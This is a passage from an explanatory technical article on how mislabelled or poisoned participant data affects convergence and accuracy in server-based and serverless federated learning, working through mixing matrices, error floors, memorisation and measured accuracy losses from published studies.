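# Bad participant data in decentralised federated training: effects on convergence and accuracy

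## What is decentralised federated training, and what counts as bad data?

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, such as phones, hospitals, banks or weather stations, train a machine-learning model together without sharing their data. They exchange the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than photographs, patient records or measurements. Jung (2026), in *Federated Learning*, uses the term for a family of methods that train models where the data arise.

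Most of these models learn from labelled examples, each consisting of features (such as the pixels of an image) and a label (such as the digit shown). The model predicts the label from the features, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Training treats every label as correct, so a wrong label pulls the model towards a wrong answer. In federated learning, only the participant that holds the example can check it.

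### One round, with and without a server

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, FedAvg. In each round a central server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model. Each of them trains that model on its own data for one or more passes and sends the result back. The server averages the returned models, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round. If participant $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, the participants in the round hold $n$ between them, and $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model that participant $k$ returns, the new model is

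$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

A participant with 6,000 examples thus counts ten times as much as one with 600. The server cannot verify the reported dataset size $n_k$, so a participant can gain influence by overstating it.

FedAvg averages the parameters of models that participants train separately, and it relies on everyone beginning each round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by averaging two digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. When both had started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone, but it performed badly when they had started from different random parameters.

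The word "decentralized" in McMahan and colleagues' title refers to where the data are stored; a server still runs the training. In the stricter sense, decentralised federated learning has no server. The usual reasons for removing it, according to *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), are that training stops if the server goes offline, and that an attacker who controls the server can corrupt the model or leak information. Dhasade, Pouwelse and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Federated Learning without a Server*, add that suitable hardware may not exist or may cost too much to run, and they tested a serverless system with up to 1,000 participants. Some central authority often remains because, as the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out, somebody still has to choose the model and find out what went wrong when training fails.

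Without a server, the participants form a network in which a link means that two of them can exchange models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, break the round into local update, exchange and aggregation. Each participant trains its own model on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, and combines what it receives with what it has. There is no global model at any moment, only as many slightly different models as there are participants. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) describes local training followed by neighbourhood averaging as still the prevalent form, with all participants starting from identical parameters. Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, carry the FedAvg weights over to the neighbourhood:

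$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{j \in N(i)} n_j\, \tilde w_j}{\sum_{j \in N(i)} n_j},$$

where $N(i)$ contains participant $i$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde w_j$ is participant $j$'s model after local training.

### The mixing matrix

Theorists usually write the averaging step as a table of weights called the mixing matrix. Its entry $W_{ij}$ is the share of participant $j$'s model in participant $i$'s new model, and is zero where no link exists. In *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020), Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues require the matrix to be symmetric and "doubly stochastic", meaning that every row and column adds up to one. A common choice, the Metropolis–Hastings weights, gives a link between $i$ and $j$ the smaller of $1/(d_i+1)$ and $1/(d_j+1)$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours participant $i$ has. Each participant's own model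 gets the remaining weight.

Take three participants in a line, A–B–C. A and C have one neighbour each and B has two, so both links get a weight of 1/3:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose each model is a single number. A and B have good data and arrive at 0, while C has wrong labels and arrives at 9. One averaging step turns (0, 0, 9) into (0, 3, 6), and a second gives (1, 3, 5). C's error reaches A in two steps, even though A and C never exchange messages. With further averaging, all three converge to 3. Because each column of averaging weights adds up to one, the sum of the three numbers never changes, and each participant has exactly a third of the influence on the outcome, wherever it is in the line.

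Weighting by dataset size does not guarantee this. If the three datasets are equally large, A takes half of its new model from B, C does the same, and B takes a third from each of the three. Repeated averaging then gives B three sevenths of the influence and A and C two sevenths each. A bad value of 9 moves the common result to about 2.6 if it starts at an end and to about 3.9 if it starts in the middle. A theorem about doubly stochastic weights, like the weights in Peng and colleagues' analysis, therefore does not automatically apply to the rule that Sabella and colleagues tested.

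The matrix also determines how quickly averaging brings the models together. Koloskova and colleagues measure this with a number $p$, defined so that each averaging step shrinks the squared distance between the models and their average to at most $1-p$ times its previous value. If every participant is linked to every other, $p=1$ and one step brings all the models to the average. In a ring of $n$ participants, $p$ falls in proportion to $1/n^2$, so doubling the number of participants roughly quadruples the number of steps needed.

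### When good data differ

Participants with good data can also produce conflicting updates when their data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each participant's examples amount to a random draw from one common pool, and heterogeneous, or non-IID, otherwise. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists the ways this happens. Inputs can vary, as when people write the same words with a different slant. Classes can vary in frequency, as with kangaroos, which are found in Australia and in zoos. The same label can cover things that look different, such as a parked car with and without snow, and the right label for an input can depend on the person. Some participants also hold far more data than others.

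Heterogeneous data can slow training even when no one has deliberately mislabelled it. McMahan and colleagues divided MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, among 100 participants so that most held only two of the ten digits. With one setting of FedAvg, their network took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this split, compared with 20 rounds on an IID split. Slow training alone is therefore poor evidence of bad data. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the problem to "client drift", in which each participant's model moves towards the minimum of its own loss during local training, which may be far from the minimum of the shared loss.

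When participants give the same input different labels, they may really disagree, or some of the labels may be wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (2024) illustrates this case with a participant that has swapped the labels of two digits, by mistake or on purpose. From outside, a participant whose users judge a film review differently looks the same as one that has labelled it wrongly. Data are bad only relative to a task, when they lead training away from the answer that the good participants want.

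### Forms and causes of bad data

Label noise, meaning wrong labels on training examples, is the most studied kind of bad data. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for federated training with wrong labels, defines the forms of label noise by the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries label $j$. In symmetric noise with rate $\varepsilon$ and $C$ classes, each wrong label has probability $\varepsilon/(C-1)$. With ten digits and a rate of 40%, an image of a 3 keeps its label with probability 0.6 and carries each of the nine wrong labels with probability of about 0.044. In one-directional noise, also called asymmetric or pairwise noise, all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, so 40% of the 3s might be labelled 8.

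A noise rate appears to mean little unless the form of the noise is also known. With ten classes, the true label remains the most common one until the rate reaches 90% if the noise is symmetric, but only until 50% if it is one-directional.

Real mistakes follow neither pattern exactly, since people mislabel hard cases more often than easy ones. This is called example-dependent noise, because the chance of an error depends on the input as well as its class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) provides real errors of this kind, made by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were paid to relabel CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

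In federated training, the amount of label noise can also vary between participants. Liang and colleagues simulate both a single noise rate for the whole federation and a separate rate for each participant. In the second setting, each participant confuses only the classes it holds. They reason that a dentist may mistake one dental disease for another but is unlikely to diagnose lung cancer.

Label flipping means systematically relabelling one class as another. In Peng and colleagues' digit experiment, the poisoned participant relabels every digit $b$ as $9-b$, so its 0s become 9s and its 1s become 8s. This is one-directional noise at a rate of 100% for that participant and 0% for the rest.

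Inputs can also be faulty while their labels stay unchanged. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* mentions low-resolution cameras and faulty preprocessing that inverts the pixels, an error that a server cannot see directly. Sabella and colleagues used a generative network to make images that are labelled 9 but look like a 4. At their highest setting, the result hardly differs from a label flip. Whether the image and label are misleading together seems to matter more than which of them is at fault.

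Bad data can come from honest error, cheap labelling or deliberate attack. Liang and colleagues cite hospitals with few resources, which misdiagnose more often, and a phone user may tap "not relevant" by accident. Cheap labelling left 39.46% of the labels wrong in Clothing1M, a large set of clothing pictures from shopping websites. As an example of an attack, Peng and colleagues describe users of a social platform who mark harmful posts as safe to skew a moderation model. Identical wrong labels do the same harm whatever the motive, but an attacker can choose the most damaging ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes accidental failures as generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

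### Data poisoning and Byzantine behaviour

How much harm an attacker can do depends on what it controls. In data poisoning, a participant corrupts its training data but otherwise follows the protocol. A Byzantine participant can send any message, collude with others, and adapt to what the honest participants send. Because it could send any model that poisoned data can produce, a defence with a guarantee against Byzantine behaviour also covers data poisoning.

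The reverse does not hold. In the three-participant line, C's wrong labels led it to 9. A Byzantine C could send nine million, and plain averaging would include it. Peng and colleagues' favourable results for plain averaging depend on the gradient from poisoned data staying within a fixed distance, $A$, of the good participants' average gradient. They argue that wrong labels can meet this condition, citing a proof for softmax regression, a simple classifier. Arbitrary messages can exceed that distance. Much of the disagreement over whether plain averaging withstands bad participants arises because some researchers assume participants with bad data and others assume Byzantine ones.

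*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) conjectured that manipulated updates are provably stronger than poisoned data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this for training with a server. Earlier work had found similar guarantees for the loss on the training data under both threats, but they differ in generalisation, the gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones. The 2025 paper bounds this gap through stability, which measures how much the outcome can change if one honest training example changes. With $f$ misbehaving participants out of $n$, data poisoning adds a term of order $f/(n-f)$, while manipulated updates (Byzantine behaviour) add at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once $f$ reaches a third of $n$. Ignoring constant factors, 49 bad participants out of 100 give about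 0.96 in the first formula and 4.9 in the second.

In the proof, Byzantine participants are more powerful than poisoned data because they can watch the honest messages and switch behaviour when a single example changes, whereas poisoned data are fixed before training starts. The comparison covers convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, and one robust aggregator (a combining rule that limits the influence of outliers). When fewer than a third of participants are Byzantine, Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for the Byzantine case.

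### What "convergence" means

Researchers use "convergence" to mean three different things: the participants' models come to match one another, the loss stops falling, or the model reaches the solution that clean data would have given. Bad data can prevent the third without preventing the first two.

The three appear separately in Peng and colleagues' theorem for plain averaging with a doubly stochastic matrix. After $K$ rounds, the bound on disagreement among the good participants has shrunk in proportion to $1/K$. The squared gradient of their average loss would be zero at a clean solution. Its bound has one part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ and another, of order $\delta^2A^2$, that does not shrink, where $\delta$ is the share of bad participants in the whole network. This second part is the error floor, the error that remains however long training runs.

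The line of three participants gives a numerical example of the floor. Let each participant's loss be half the squared distance between its model and the value that best fits its data, which is 0 for A and B and 9 for C. With small enough steps, training takes all three models to about 3, where the average of the three losses is lowest. The models agree and training has settled, but the best value for the good participants, A and B, is 0. At 3, the gradient of their average loss is still 3. Since $\delta = 1/3$ and $A = 9$, the formula gives $\delta^2A^2 = 9$, which is the square of that gradient.

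Peng and colleagues' experiments also show that models can agree without being correct. In one network of ten participants, one of which flipped its labels, the good participants' models agreed almost perfectly by the end of training under every combining rule tested, including the runs where accuracy dropped.

Speed needs its own measure, usually the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy. Some of McMahan and colleagues' runs never reached the target in the time allowed, and the missing value doesn't show whether a run was improving slowly or had stopped improving.

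### Measuring accuracy, and deciding whether it is usable

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. The test labels must be right even if the training labels are not. Without a server, each participant has its own model, with its own accuracy. Sabella and colleagues mostly average the accuracies of the individual models. Peng and colleagues average the good participants' models and measure the accuracy of the resulting model, which no participant holds unless the good participants' models are all identical.

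A single accuracy figure can also hide a ruined class. The F1 score looks at one class at a time and combines precision (of the images the model calls 4, how many are 4s) with recall (of the real 4s, how many it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In Sabella and colleagues' harshest serverless test, which had 50 participants, 90% of the 9s were corrupted to look like 4s. Overall accuracy fell by at most 10 percentage points, but the F1 score for 9 fell from 0.982 to 0.758. The F1 score for 4 fell further, from 0.989 to 0.640, even though the images of 4s were clean.

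Whether such a model is still usable depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the same training on clean data shows how much harm the bad data did, while comparing it with pooled training, in which one computer holds all the data including the bad examples, shows whether the federated arrangement helped or hurt. In a milder test, Sabella and colleagues put all the corrupted 9s on one participant, and the serverless F1 score for the digit 4 was 0.927. This was lower than the 0.986 from clean serverless training but clearly higher than the 0.837 from pooled training on corrupted data.

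A participant deciding whether to join would naturally compare federated training with training alone. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) warns that heterogeneity by itself can make federated training perform worse than local training. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of test examples. For instance, a participant that holds only examples of the digit 7 can train a model that always answers "7". That model will be perfect on the participant's own data but right only about a tenth of the time on a balanced test of all ten digits.

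Finally, usable accuracy depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, McMahan and colleagues reached 85% with FedAvg and 86% with pooled training, while the best methods of the time scored 96.5%. FedAvg almost matched pooled training, but its model would still have been useless for a job that required 95%. Usable accuracy therefore has to meet the task's requirement in every class that matters to it, and beat what a good participant could achieve alone.

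## Why does bad data slow training or move the point it reaches?

Bad data affects training through the gradients it produces. Suppose that all participants have equal weight and take one small gradient step per round, and let $g$ be the average gradient of the good participants at the current model. Plain averaging updates the model using $g+e$ instead of $g$, where $e$ is the error that the bad participants add. If $e$ points directly against $g$ but stays smaller than $g$ and shrinks to zero with it, the model takes smaller steps toward the same solution, so training slows. If $e$ is not zero where $g$ is zero, the model cannot settle at the good participants' solution, and the end point moves.

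Without a server, the same holds for the average of all participants' models if the mixing matrix is doubly stochastic. The difference is that each participant computes its gradient at its own slightly different model.

### How far the end point can move

Let a fraction $\delta$ of the participants be bad, and let each bad participant's gradient lie at most a distance $A$ from $g$. If $b$ is the average of the bad gradients, the plain average over everyone is

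$$(1-\delta)\,g+\delta\, b \;=\; g+\delta\,(b-g).$$

Vectors that all lie within $A$ of $g$ have an average that also lies within $A$ of $g$, so the error $\delta(b-g)$ is at most $\delta A$ long. Training settles where $g=-\delta(b-g)$, so the good participants' gradient there can be up to $\delta A$ long. The square of this bound is the error floor of order $\delta^2A^2$ from the previous section.

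*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound of the same order on the error when training uses a server. Errors from computing gradients on randomly chosen examples cancel over many rounds, but bad participants can shift the gradient in the same direction every round.

Suppose ten participants jointly choose a single number $x$. Each has the loss $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$, so its gradient is $x-a$. Nine have $a=0$, and one with bad data has $a=10$. The good and bad gradients always differ by 10, so $A=10$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\delta A=1$. The averaged gradient is $x-1$, so training settles at $x=1$ instead of 0.

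The bad participant does not slow training. With a step size of 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the end point, so 44 rounds remove 99% of the initial distance, whether the end point is 0 or 1. The training loss, averaged over all ten participants, is 5 at the correct answer, $x=0$, and 4.5 at $x=1$, so moving to the wrong answer looks like progress.

The end point moves by exactly $\delta A$ here because the losses have a curvature of 1, meaning the gradient grows by one for each unit of distance. If the good participants' loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, the end point moves by at most $\delta A/\mu$. The same bad gradient can therefore move the end point further where the good data constrain the model only weakly.

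In simple models, a wrong label can produce only a limited gradient. A classifier uses the softmax function to turn its scores for the classes into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is $p-y$, where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. No entry of $p-y$ can be larger than 1 in size, whatever the label. For softmax regression on non-negative inputs such as pixel values, Peng and colleagues show that, even if every label is wrong, $A$ is at most $2\sqrt{C}$ times the length of the longest average input vector held by any participant, where $C$ is the number of classes. In their harsher attack, the poisoned participant gives each example the label with the lowest probability under the current model, which makes $p-y$ about as large as a label can make it. $A$ stayed bounded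 in those experiments too, including the ones with neural networks.

### How random wrong labels slow the first steps

The expression $p-y$ also explains the slowdown. Suppose that an untrained classifier gives each of $C$ classes the probability $1/C$, and that the labels contain symmetric noise at rate $\varepsilon$. Let $y$ now be the correct label of an image, and let $u$ be the list with $1/C$ in every place. Averaged over the noise, the label has $1-\varepsilon$ on the true class and $\varepsilon/(C-1)$ on each of the others. This is the same as $s\,y+(1-s)\,u$, with $s=1-\varepsilon C/(C-1)$. The average first gradient is therefore

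$$u-\big[s\,y+(1-s)\,u\big]=s\,(u-y).$$

Correct labels would have given $u-y$, where $u$ is the uniform prediction. The noise multiplies the length of this vector by $s$ and leaves its direction unchanged. With ten classes and 30% wrong labels, $s=1-0.3\times10/9=2/3$, so the same early progress takes about 1.5 times as many steps. If the label errors depend only on the class and all predictions start out uniform, the factor applies to the whole first gradient, because the gradient for every parameter depends linearly on $p-y$, the prediction minus the label.

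*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same noise in a way that makes the factor $s$ easier to understand. Suppose we redraw each label with probability $r$, choosing at random from all $C$ classes, including the true one. The noise rate is then $(C-1)r/C$, and $s$ is $1-r$. With ten classes, a noise rate of 30% means redrawing a third of the labels. At the first step, the redrawn labels pull equally towards every class and cancel on average, so the model learns only from the other two thirds.

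Label flipping works differently, because its errors all push the model towards the same wrong class. The table shows the average first gradient on the scores for an image of a 3. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a score with a negative entry rises.

| Score for | Correct labels | 30% symmetric noise | 40% of 3s labelled 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.067 | −0.3 |
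| each other digit | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.1 |

Symmetric noise shrinks every entry by a third. Flipping reverses the sign of the entry for 8, so training raises the score for 8 on images of 3s.

If only some participants have noisy labels, with a combined share $q$ of the averaging weight, the factor for symmetric noise becomes

$$(1-q)+q\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon C}{C-1}\right)=1-\frac{q\,\varepsilon\, C}{C-1}.$$

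If noisy participants hold a fifth of the weight ($q=0.2$) and their noise rate is 30% ($\varepsilon=0.3$), the first gradient is about 0.93 of its size on clean data, a delay of roughly 7%. Only the product $q\varepsilon$ matters, so a fifth of the weight at 30% noise slows the first step as much as three fifths at 10%. This assumes that all participants hold the same mix of classes. If the noisy participants are the only ones with any 3s, the gradient for the 3s falls to two thirds however small $q$ is.

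After the first step, predictions are no longer uniform and a second term appears. *Prototype-Anchored Learning for Learning with Imperfect Annotations* (2022) contains a proof that, for any loss function, symmetric noise turns the average loss into

$$L_{\text{noisy}}=\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon C}{C-1}\right)L_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}\sum_{k=1}^{C}L_k ,$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss if every example carried the label $k$. For cross-entropy, the sum is lowest when predictions are uniform, so it pulls the model back from confident answers. At 30% noise, the ideal prediction for a clear 3 is no longer 100% but 70%, with 3.3% for each other digit. The end point has moved, but the most likely class is still the right one.

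A similar formula holds for error rates. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), the error rate measured against symmetrically noisy labels is $s$ times the true error rate plus the noise rate $\varepsilon$. Two models with true error rates of 10% and 20% would show 36.7% and 43.3% on labels with 30% noise. The better model still has the lower measured error, but the gap is a third smaller. With unlimited data, symmetric noise below a rate of $(C-1)/C$ would therefore delay training from reaching the right classifier but not lead it to a different one.

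*Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning* (Ke, Huang and Liu, 2022) reports slower convergence in experiments on CIFAR-10 with 4 and 15 participants. One participant's training loss fell more slowly as the share of wrong labels rose from 0 to 8%. At 8%, the formula predicts a delay of only about 10%. Training loss is also a poor measure of speed here, because wrong labels keep it higher even when learning is no slower. For example, a model that correctly recognises a 3 has a high loss if the image is labelled 8.

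### Where deep networks differ

These calculations are illustrations using a quadratic loss, which has one lowest point. The loss of a deep network has many low regions, and early errors can affect which one training reaches. The factor $s$ describes an average at one moment, and a finite dataset leaves random errors around that average. Some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale the gradients, which can undo much of the shrinkage.

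Deep networks also have more capacity than the single number in the example, which forced the ten participants to compromise because it could not be both 0 and 10. A large network can answer "3" for nearly every 3 and "8" for the one image that somebody mislabelled. The training losses of good and bad participants can then all approach zero at the same model. The good participants' gradient vanishes there too, so a floor measured in gradients would not reveal a drop in accuracy on new images.

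### Memorisation

Researchers call this fitting of individual wrong labels memorisation, and it usually happens late in training. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked it in ordinary training on one computer. They gave 40% of the 60,000 MNIST training images a random wrong label and trained a small network for 200 epochs (passes through the data), repeating the run with ten random seeds. After five epochs, the network gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at about the same time, at 96.5%. The network had memorised half of the wrong labels by about epoch 20 and 98% of them by the end, when test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%.

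With clean labels, the same network peaked at 98.6% accuracy. The wrong labels lowered that peak by about two percentage points, and memorisation then reduced accuracy by another thirty.

The network learns the correctly labelled images before the mislabelled ones. All 3s have strokes in common, so the gradients from the correctly labelled 3s add up and outweigh the scattered gradients from the mislabelled ones. Once the network recognises the correctly labelled images, their error, $p-y$, is close to zero. The mislabelled images still have large errors, so they now supply most of the gradient, and the network can fit them only by using details peculiar to each image.

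*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network. In the paper's artificial data, each example combines a signal shared by its class with its own random noise. The network first classifies every example by its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later it uses the individual noise to fit some of the wrong labels, and its test error ends up at least half the flip rate (half the lower rate if the two classes have different rates). The test examples in this proof reuse noise patterns from the training set, so the size of the error may not carry over to other data.

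Networks can fit wrong labels faster than correct ones at the very start of training. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, observed this in networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, using the whole training set for every step, and in a three-layer network on MNIST. Federated participants usually train on small batches, so this may rarely affect them, but it means early stopping can't be assumed to protect against wrong labels.

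Memorisation can also hide a learned rule without erasing it. In the same experiments, with 80% of the labels wrong, Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights and recovered near-perfect test accuracy.

### Local epochs and averaging

A participant that trains for several local epochs per round can fit the wrong labels in its own data before averaging. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for training with wrong labels, divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants, about 500 images each on average. With five local epochs and batches of 64, each participant takes roughly 40 steps per round. In that many steps, it can fit its correct labels first and then the wrong ones, whereas with one step per round, a wrong label would contribute only to a single averaged gradient.

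Local training can also change how far the end point moves. If the bad participant in the ten-participant example has a loss a tenth as steep, its weak gradient moves the result only to about 0.11 with one step per round. If everyone trains to completion before averaging, nine participants return 0, the bad one returns 10, and the average is 1. With a loss ten times as steep as the original, the result is about 5.3 with single steps but still 1 with complete local training. Long local training therefore gives a bad participant its full share of influence even when its gradient is weak, and limits it to that share when its gradient is strong.

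*Revisiting Early-Learning Regularization* (Kim, Kim and Yun, 2024) measured memorisation on CIFAR-10 just before and just after a server averaged the models. In the IID test, 80% of the participants had noisy labels, at rates spread between 0 and 100%. By the last round, the noisy participants' own models had fitted 100% of their wrong labels, and the averaged model had fitted 72%. When the data were non-IID and every participant had noisy labels, the figures were 80.5% and 32%.

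Averaging participants' models removes part of what local training has memorised. *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2024) suggests two reasons. Gradients from correct labels are similar across participants and reinforce one another, while those from wrong labels differ and partly cancel. Each round also restarts local training from the averaged model, which cuts memorisation short.

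Errors should cancel less without a server, at least within one round. If the erroneous parts of $K$ updates were equally long and pointed in independent random directions, their average would be about $1/\sqrt{K}$ times as long. That is a tenth for a server that averages 100 models, but half for a participant that averages its own model with those of three neighbours. Later rounds mix the models further. Errors that many participants share, such as the same label flip, do not cancel with or without a server.

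Tian and colleagues tested how much averaging helps by comparing federated training with pooled training on CIFAR-10, with ten participants and fewer than 19% wrong labels. The averaged model memorised at most 30% of the wrong labels in 200 rounds, and its test accuracy did not drop as it did in pooled training. This could be partly because the averaged model trained less. With one local epoch and a fifth of the participants in each round, 200 rounds amount to only about 40 passes through the data, against 200 for pooled training. But the averaged model also memorised less with ten local epochs and all participants in every round, about 2,000 passes in total. Averaging itself therefore seems to slow memorisation, although these comparisons used a single random seed. At noise rates of 50% and 80%, the averaged model still memorised more slowly but sometimes failed to reach the best accuracy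 of pooled training.

Ke and colleagues, by contrast, trained with four participants and no more than 8% wrong labels. The averaged model's test accuracy fell after about 20 rounds, so averaging evidently does not always prevent the decline.

Test accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a model has memorised noisy labels in federated training. *Towards Federated Learning against Noisy Labels via Local Self-Regularization* (2022) reported that FedAvg's accuracy rose and then gradually fell, with a warm-up of about 20 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Jiang and colleagues found roughly the same curve when the data were IID and all participants had the same noise rate, but not when noise rates differed between participants, whether the data were IID or non-IID. They concluded that memorisation alone cannot explain the harm from noisy labels.

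That conclusion seems right, but the missing peak does not show that memorisation had stopped. Kim and colleagues also gave participants different noise rates and found heavy memorisation when they checked the wrong labels directly. Participants with mostly clean data may keep improving the shared patterns while others memorise their wrong labels, which would hide the peak.

### Dimensional collapse

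Jiang and colleagues looked for a further explanation in the network's representations, the lists of numbers it computes from each image just before the final layer assigns a class. In a network that separates many classes well, the representations usually vary along many directions. In dimensional collapse, they vary mainly along a few, which makes the classes harder to separate.

To look for collapse, they passed the test images through the final averaged models and calculated the covariance matrix of the representations. Its singular values measure how much the representations vary in each independent direction. With both IID and non-IID data, models trained with more label noise had smaller singular values, most clearly among the 20 largest.

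Jiang and colleagues describe a decrease in scale and interpret it as collapse, but smaller values alone do not prove collapse. If the variation along three directions falls from (1, 1, 1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the representations have shrunk but still use all three directions. They have collapsed if it falls to (1, 0.01, 0.01), because they then lie almost on a line. A training penalty on correlated dimensions improved almost every method Jiang and colleagues tried, which fits their interpretation. However, the penalty was adapted from a technique for non-IID data, so some of the improvement may have come from handling the differences between participants better, not from countering the wrong labels.

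## How much accuracy is lost as the share of wrong labels grows?

In the most detailed benchmark, making 10% of labels randomly wrong lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when participants held similar data, and by 13 to 24 points when each held only three of ten classes. With similar data, accuracy falls faster as the share of wrong labels rises, but when each participant holds only three classes, the first 10% causes the largest drop. All the measurements below come from image classifiers trained with a server, so they are only a rough guide to training without one.

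### A linear upper bound

Ke and colleagues gave the earliest formal answer in 2022. For a model with parameters $W$, let $L^\dagger(W)$ be its average loss when every label is correct, and $L(W)$ its average loss when the labels contain the participants' errors. They call the gap between the two, $G(W)=|L^\dagger(W)-L(W)|$, the generalisation error. More often, that term means the gap between training examples and new ones. Their theorem states that

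$$G(W)\;\le\;\Omega\,\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,D_k,\qquad\text{where}\quad D_k=\mathbb{E}_X\sum_i\big|P_k(i\mid X)-P(i\mid X)\big|.$$

Here $P(i\mid X)$ is the true probability that input $X$ belongs to class $i$, and $P_k(i\mid X)$ is the probability that participant $k$ labels it $i$. $D_k$ is the sum of the differences between these probabilities over all classes, averaged over inputs, and measures how far the participant's labelling departs from the truth. The factor $n_k/n$ weights each participant by its share of the data. The multiplier $\Omega$ is the size of the largest score the network can give to any class.

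If every input has one correct class, the weighted sum of the $D_k$ is twice the average noise rate, because a wrong label moves probability from one class to another. In Ke and colleagues' example, two participants each hold 25 points, and one has mislabelled three. The combined noise rate is 3/50, or 6%, and the weighted sum is 3/25, or 12%.

The proof uses the fact that the cross-entropy loss for label $i$ is a term that depends on all the scores minus the score for class $i$. A wrong label changes only which score is subtracted, and no score exceeds $\Omega$ in size. The first term cancels only if all participants draw their inputs from the same distribution, so the theorem does not cover a network in which one participant holds only 3s and another only 8s.

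The upper bound rises in a straight line, but the true value can follow any curve below it or stay at zero. The bound also limits the gap between two losses rather than the loss of accuracy. For example, a digit classifier that gives the correct class a score of 5 and every other class 0 is right about every image, yet with 30% wrong labels $G$ is $5\times0.3=1.5$ and the bound is 3. If a classifier instead gives all ten digits the same score, the gap is zero and it is right a tenth of the time.

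$\Omega$ can also grow during training. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Ke and colleagues replace $\Omega$ with the path norm, which multiplies the sizes of the weights along each route through the network and adds up the results. They show that the path norm grows no faster than a power of the number of rounds when there is a server, but they can guarantee only an exponential limit without one. This weaker guarantee is not evidence that serverless training suffers more, and they acknowledge that the bound may be loose.

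### How straight is the measured curve?

Ke and colleagues divided MNIST equally between two participants. They varied each participant's noise rate from 0 to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 100 combinations. A straight-line fit on the share of wrong labels accounted for 98% of the variation in the averaged model's accuracy ($R^2 = 0.98$).

A straight line can fit equally well when the relationship is curved. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran 500 rounds of training on MNIST with ten participants and symmetric label noise between 0 and 70%. When the data were IID, raising the share of wrong labels from 0 to 10% lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, while raising it from 60% to 70% lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. A straight line through the eight results still has an $R^2$ of about 0.98.

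In Ke and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy also fell roughly in a straight line as noise increased, then more steeply past a threshold, whose value they do not give. This happened under FedAvg and two alternatives, SCAFFOLD and FedNova. The tests used 4 and 15 participants, all with the same noise rate, up to 8%. The researchers chose this range because an earlier study found an error rate of about 4.8% among human labellers. In the same experiments, training slowed and the model overfitted after about 20 rounds.

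Liang and colleagues' IID results lie between two simple predictions. With unlimited data, symmetric noise would barely reduce accuracy until the noise rate approached 90%. A model that was wrong on new images as often as its training labels were wrong would lose about one percentage point of accuracy for every 1% of noise. At 30% noise, the model was right on 81% of test images, compared with 99% after clean training and the 70% predicted for a model that copied the noise. There were enough correct labels to train a much more accurate model, so memorisation probably explains a good part of the loss.

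### Errors that depend on the example

*Price of Stability in Quality-Aware Federated Learning* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared random label errors with errors that depended on the image. Five participants each held 12,000 MNIST images, with up to about 20% wrong labels. In one condition, the errors were random. In the other, an imperfect network relabelled the images (80% accuracy gave about 20% wrong labels), so whether an image was mislabelled depended on what it looked like.

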